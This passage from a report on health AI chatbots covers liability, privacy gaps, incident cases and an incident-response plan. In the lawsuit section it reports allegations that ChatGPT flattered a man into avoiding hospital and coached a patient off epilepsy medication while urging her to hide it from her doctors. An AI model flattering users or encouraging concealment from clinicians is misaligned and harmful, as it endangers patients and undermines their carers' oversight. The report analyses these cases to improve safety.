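The AMA proposes matching liability to control. Its October brief, as Nonalgorithmic summarises it, assigns accountability according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". In the potassium case, the service would bear most of the responsibility if it hid the drug list and set the pace, while the doctor would bear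 more if she had the list in front of her and time to read it.

This is a good principle, but the AMA's policy of 9 November is more protective of its members. The AMA wants laws that shield physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, and that hold the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable instead of the physician when a defective product harms a patient (NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). Protecting a doctor who rejects the AI makes sense, since review is pointless if disagreeing is legally risky. But that protection shouldn't cover a doctor who carelessly rejects good advice. And a missing drug list may be both a defect in the product and something a careful reviewer would notice. If the defect automatically cleared the doctor, she would have less reason to check for it.

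Putting liability mainly on the service would avoid both problems. The service sets the workload, designs the screen and earns the revenue, and it can spread the cost of insurance over all its users. A licensing board could still discipline a reviewer who never opened the record. The drawback is that a small company might have to charge more or close, and some users would lose access. That is a reason to require insurance before launch rather than leave the risk with the contractor or the patient.

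Others would remove the reviewer. In a JAMA viewpoint quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, several authors predict that AI alone is likely to give better care in "cognitive medical functions" than physicians working with or without AI. Two of them are the chief executive of an AI health company and a venture capitalist. If they are right, a nominal reviewer costs money, adds errors and blurs responsibility, and patients would be better off with a company that took direct responsibility for its AI. Even if their prediction is wrong, a company that wants to drop review should also have to give up the defence that a doctor approved the answer.

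Until the law settles, the reviewing clinician's best protection is her contract. It should state her workload limit and her right to reject outputs, require a record of what was on her screen, and make the service pay for claims that arise when she followed its procedures. Lawmakers could also define the reviewer's job more tightly. The Doctors Not AI Act, a House bill on insurance denials, would require a licensed clinician with relevant expertise to assess the case independently, according to ExecutiveGov. A clinician who only signs off on the software's decision wouldn't meet that standard.

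### Health data outside the clinic

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most health-care providers and the companies that handle data for them. It protects the woman's potassium result while her clinic holds it. When she copies the result into a chatbot run by a company that doesn't handle data for her clinic, HIPAA generally doesn't protect the copy. HIPAA also doesn't cover data from smartwatches, fitness trackers and health rings (*Senate bill aims to close HIPAA gap for wearable health data*, Becker's Hospital Review).

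Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its breach rule requires many health apps to notify users if their data reaches someone they did not authorize. Washington state's My Health My Data Act requires consent for many uses of consumer health data and lets users sue. In the EU and the UK, data-protection law treats health data as a special category whoever holds it, and a consumer app usually needs the user's explicit consent to process it.

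The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) points out that federal privacy laws weren't written for patient data used to train an AI model, or for data that nobody can retrieve and delete afterwards. Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act would require the health department to write rules on how much data companies may use for training. As introduced, it would also have made developers tell users that HIPAA doesn't apply. The committee removed that requirement from the version it reported on 4 August, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026), a post on a health-data vendor's blog.

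A company can give the notice anyway, on the screen where the user connects her records. It also needs to plan for the chatbot handing her over to a clinician. If HIPAA covers the clinician's practice, the summary the clinician receives becomes part of a protected medical record, while the original chat may stay outside HIPAA. The company then holds two copies of the same potassium result under different rules, and has to know which copy it may use for advertising, research or training.

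## Handling failures and the damage to reputation

When a health AI service gives a wrong answer, the company has hours to stop that answer from reaching someone else and perhaps a day before it has to comment publicly, though courts can take years to decide who pays. Several services have already been through this, and their mistakes are fairly well documented, but the damage to their reputations is much harder to establish.

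### Tessa, Koko and Babylon

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that taught people to feel better about their bodies. Researchers had written its replies in advance, and a randomised trial found that it reduced women's concerns about weight. In 2023 the charity closed its human helpline and pointed people to other resources, including Tessa. In late May the activist Sharon Maxwell posted that Tessa had recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. A charity executive reportedly called her account a lie before seeing her screenshots. The charity withdrew Tessa within about a day.

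NPR reported that Cass, the company running Tessa, had added generative AI to the chatbot in 2022. Cass said its contract allowed the change, while the charity said it hadn't known about it. The trial had therefore tested a version that people were no longer using. The charity's chief executive said more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without such a reply coming to light, but this is reassuring only if someone was reading the replies.

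In January 2023, Rob Morris, co-founder of Koko, a service whose users send each other supportive messages, wrote on Twitter that GPT-3 had helped write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. A volunteer without clinical training checked each draft and could edit it before sending it. Recipients rated these messages more highly than messages people wrote alone. Koko still dropped the feature because, as Morris put it, "simulated empathy feels weird, empty". Critics accused Koko of experimenting on distressed people without proper consent. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that users had known about it. The controversy was about disclosure, since nobody reported a harmful message.

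Babylon Health, a London company, overstated what its AI could do. In 2018 it announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for British GPs, compared with an average pass mark of 72%. Fraser, Coiera and Wong replied in *The Lancet* that Babylon had no convincing evidence that its system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation. David Watkins, a cancer specialist, spent years posting examples of Babylon's chatbot missing signs of serious illness. In a 2020 statement, Babylon called him a "troll" but accepted that he had found 20 genuine errors in about 2,400 tests. The UK's medical device regulator later told Watkins that it shared his concerns.

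Babylon kept growing through all of this. Its London practice reached more than 100,000 patients, and the company listed in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion. It collapsed in 2023 after heavy losses, and there is little sign that patients had left over safety concerns.

### Google's health summaries

In January 2026 the Guardian reported errors in the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what many of these patients need. Another listed normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and other factors. The woman with a potassium level of 5.6 has the same problem with her lab's range.

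Google said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that many of the summaries were accurate and well sourced. It then removed the summaries for two of the liver searches a journalist had tried, but users could still get them by wording the search slightly differently. As with Tessa, outsiders found the fault. Google has published no data on how many people read the summaries and acted on them.

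### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Three legal actions from 2026 make allegations about medical advice from ChatGPT. Press reports to date describe no ruling on whether the allegations are true.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, used ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (21 July 2026), it at first advised him to consult a professional, but did so less often as his chats grew longer and more personal. In June 2025 he had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed a disorder of the nerves that control blood pressure and told him to recover in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July he nearly died from a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the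 lungs.

Some details in the complaint could help OpenAI. Paramedics examined Winters after the sermon and told him his condition appeared stable, so a human check also failed to find the danger. His doctors blamed the embolism on lack of movement, but they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. In that case, the advice may have delayed his diagnosis more than it caused his illness, though a five-week delay could still have been disastrous. In a press statement reported in Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, Winters said he also lost his job, his ministry and his home.

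OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that blaming chatbots alone is misguided, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Under the company's terms, people use its outputs at their "sole risk". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told CBS News that disclaimers work up to a point, until the chatbot's own statements contradict them.

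Winters wants damages and a pause on ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. He also wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. Ending the conversation then could keep the person from reading an instruction to call 911.

The second case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day for epilepsy and feared that it was affecting her speech in job interviews. She died around 12 February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the medical examiner. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that her parents sued on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a day-by-day schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors.

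The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times (Business Standard's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice*). No account of the case describes a person at OpenAI seeing any of these messages. Checking the schedule might not have helped, because the US label for lamotrigine allows doctors to withdraw it over as little as two weeks. The more basic error was planning to stop a drug that was controlling her seizures, which her neurologist said he would not have considered.

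Lawyers for Wan's family point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a firm limit, while users can override the guidance on regulated medical advice. They argue that prescription advice should have been off-limits too (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). A complete ban would also stop a chatbot from explaining what to do about a missed tablet, which is useful to someone who can't reach a pharmacist. A narrower rule would forbid the chatbot from giving any plan to stop or reduce a prescribed medicine and require it to refer the user to a clinician. That rule would have applied from Wan's first request.

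OpenAI called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the company gave a similar response in May, when the parents of a young man who died of an overdose sued over drug advice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT only on 13 February, the day after Wan died. Newer models may well be safer, but retiring a model doesn't help users who are still following a plan it wrote for them. According to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*, her family says that the company had reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 handled self-harm and emotional reliance more safely. That comparison didn't cover drug advice. OpenAI had not yet responded in court when IBTimes UK reported on the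 case.

Iowa's attorney general and seven others sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Iowa's petition cites reports of false medical advice, as well as responses that encouraged violence or self-harm (High Plains Public Radio, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and changes to the company's safety practices (TheWrap, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). In its reply, OpenAI mostly describes its protections for teenagers and says little about medical advice (KSAT, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026).

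### Whether bad publicity drives users away

The services' own figures don't show damage to their reputations. OpenAI's weekly count of people with health questions rose by about 30% between January and July, while the company faced a widely reported study of missed emergencies, the overdose suit and a suit from Florida. Use might have grown faster without the bad publicity, and some people may have left while others joined. But nobody has yet published evidence that these events damaged ChatGPT's reputation with health users, and such evidence is also missing for Tessa, Koko and Google's summaries.

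In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between betting on a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they do from one person's failure to other people. Even a careful service could therefore lose trust because of a competitor's mistakes.

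In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had, because they saw the algorithm as less responsible. This difference shrank or reversed when the algorithm seemed human or interacted with customers. A health chatbot does both, so its maker shouldn't expect much leniency.

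These findings are compatible, since a person can stop using a tool without thinking its maker is immoral. They come from short experiments in which participants learned immediately that the algorithm was wrong. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a user about her potassium level, she may not find out for weeks, if ever. This may be one reason chatbot use keeps growing.

### Whom people blame when a doctor was involved

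Adding a reviewer gives people someone else to blame. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had used no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share was about the same, 50.0%, when AI had also missed the bleed, but it was 72.9% when AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled the AI.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor's choice of drug dose harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more leniently if she had accepted AI advice to give the standard dose than if she had rejected it. Rejecting AI advice to give an unusual dose did not bring her similar leniency.

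Both results suggest that a reviewer is safest from blame when she agrees with the software, but a service needs her to disagree when the software is wrong. However, both experiments were about doctors treating their own patients, and neither tested how people would divide blame between an unseen reviewer and the company that set her pace. A service can reduce the pressure to agree by stating publicly that it is responsible for its reviewers' mistakes.

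### Error, concealment and overstated human involvement

Giving a wrong answer, hiding the error, and overstating how much a person was involved could each damage trust in a different way, but the cases involve more than one of these at once.

| Case | Clinical error | Concealment | Overstated human involvement | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Yes | Initial denial | No | Charity withdrew the chatbot |
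| Koko | None reported | Alleged and disputed | Possibly, as AI drafted messages that peers sent | Koko dropped the feature |
| Babylon | Yes | Not shown, but it attacked a critic | No, it overstated the AI | No visible loss of patients |
| Google | Yes, though Google disputes some examples | Not shown | No | Google removed some summaries |
| OpenAI | Alleged | Alleged by Florida | Winters alleges that ChatGPT implied a medical licence | Lawsuits; use grew |

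These cases don't show that concealment damages a company's reputation more than clinical error does. Koko lost a feature without any known clinical error, which fits that idea, but Babylon attacked a critic and kept growing. None of the organisations published measures of trust from before and after the incidents, and none is a clear example of a company lying about its doctors.

Experiments outside health care provide better evidence. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had people play a repeated game in which they could entrust money to a partner. Trust recovered when a partner behaved badly and then behaved well for several rounds. If the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and a promise. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when people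 thought the fault was incompetence. Denial worked better when they thought it was dishonesty, because an apology confirmed their suspicion. An apology from a company can therefore be effective after a wrong dose, but is much less effective if the company hid the error.

Hospitals offer some real-world support for being open about errors. After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts (Kachalia et al., 2010). Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but openness didn't cause the surge in lawsuits that lawyers often fear.

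Overstated claims carry a more visible legal risk because a state can sue over what a company told the public, even though an injured user can also sue over a wrong answer. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. *AI in Health Care*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats the Winters case as an early warning to reassess disclosure and escalation. Companies can do that before anything goes wrong by checking each sentence in their advertising against their logs.

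### What to log and when to pause

For every answer, the service should store the conversation, the model version, its instructions and settings, the records it used, and the time. Without the version number, engineers can't tell which users received answers from a faulty update. When a clinician reviews an answer, the service should also store what was on her screen, how long she had it open, and what she changed. For hand-overs, it should record the time of each step.

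A service that needs people to read chats for safety should tell users so when they sign up, limit who has access, and remove names wherever the reader doesn't need them. Two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action alleging that outside contractors read millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

The thresholds below are starting points for a service of the size used earlier, which sends 450 outputs a day to clinicians before release. No study has tested these thresholds.

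| Measure | Investigate | Pause the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies, from complaints and follow-up calls | Any case | The error recurs when staff repeat the question, or it probably led to a death or hospital admission |
| Complaints about answers | Twice the usual weekly number | A clinician confirms one dangerous answer and staff can reproduce it |
| Hand-overs not completed by the deadline | More than 2% in a day | More than 5% in a day |
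| Outputs that reviewers reject or substantially correct | 18 or more in a day, or none for several days | Three with the same dangerous fault |

If reviewers usually correct 2% of 450 outputs a day, they average nine corrections a day, with a standard deviation of about three. The figure of 18 is three standard deviations above that average, and chance alone would produce a day with that many corrections only about once every 200 days. A run of days without corrections also deserves attention, because the reviewers may have stopped reading the outputs.

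The service can tell an isolated mistake from a fault by trying to reproduce the error. An isolated mistake calls only for a larger audit sample, but if the same question keeps producing the same dangerous answer, the next user who asks it is at risk. Missed emergencies are the hardest failures to count because the people affected may never complain, so the service should phone a random sample of users it told to wait and ask what happened.

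Pausing will also lead some users to take their questions to a less careful chatbot. The pause should therefore cover only the smallest group of answers that certainly contains the fault, and the screen should list other places to ask.

### A wrong dose seen by 400 users

Suppose developers shorten a health chatbot's answers on a Monday. From then on, it tells users who ask how to take methotrexate for arthritis to take their dose once a day. The correct schedule is once a week, and daily use can be fatal. By Saturday, 400 people have seen the answer and a pharmacist has reported it.

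The routine audit could have missed the fault. If auditors read 2% of answers and catch 30% of the errors they read, each wrong answer has a 0.6% chance of being caught. On average, they would first catch the fault at about the 167th affected user, and there is a 9% chance that they would miss it in all 400 affected users.

1. **First 15 minutes.** The clinician on duty confirms the error and repeats the question ten times. The wrong schedule appears in nine of the answers. She switches off all dosage answers, because the update affected every drug, and directs users to a pharmacist. She doesn't need a manager's permission.

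2. **First hour.** Engineers preserve the logs and search every answer since the update for methotrexate, including brand names, misspellings and other languages. They find the 400 by what the answers mean, since the wording varies. Another team starts checking other drugs.

3. **Contact.** The service has contact details for 340 of the 400, and 120 of those take methotrexate according to their chats or records. It messages all 340 at once, while clinicians phone the 120. At six minutes a call, this takes 12 hours of clinician time, so eight clinicians can finish in an hour and a half. For the 60 people without contact details, it puts a notice at the top of the app and alerts pharmacists and poison centres.

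4. **Follow-up.** If 5% of the 120 have followed the advice, six people are in danger. Staff keep trying anyone they haven't reached, and each case stays open until a clinician knows what the person took and has arranged any treatment.

The message should begin with the correction: "Our chatbot told you to take methotrexate every day. That was wrong. People with arthritis take it once a week. If you have taken extra doses, take no more and call Poison Control now at 1-800-222-1222, even if you feel well." It should add that people taking the drug for cancer may have a different schedule and should check with their clinic before changing anything. An apology and an offer to pay for blood tests can follow. The legal team can read the message but shouldn't delay it.

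Reporting duties depend on the product. In the US, the maker of a medical device generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused, and 10 working days to report certain corrections. EU device rules allow 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. A company whose product isn't a medical device may have no such duty, but it can report voluntarily. It should do so the same day if anyone has taken the wrong dose.

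The company should also publish a statement that day with the wrong advice, the correction, the dates and the number of people affected. It shouldn't call the error isolated until it has finished checking other drugs. If it has advertised that doctors review its answers, it also has to state whether a doctor saw this one. It can publish a second statement once it knows how many people the wrong advice reached and whether anyone was harmed.

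Before restoring dosage answers, the developers need to find out why the shorter format changed the schedule and why their tests missed it. They should add a fixed rule that compares every dose and interval with an approved drug list and blocks any mismatch. Then they should test the system on at least 300 different dosage questions, including some about other weekly medicines, and on the full set of emergency vignettes. Even if it makes no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, so clinicians should at first approve each dosage answer before release. For methotrexate, they should continue until the evidence supports a much lower rate. Someone outside the development team should decide whether to switch the feature back on.
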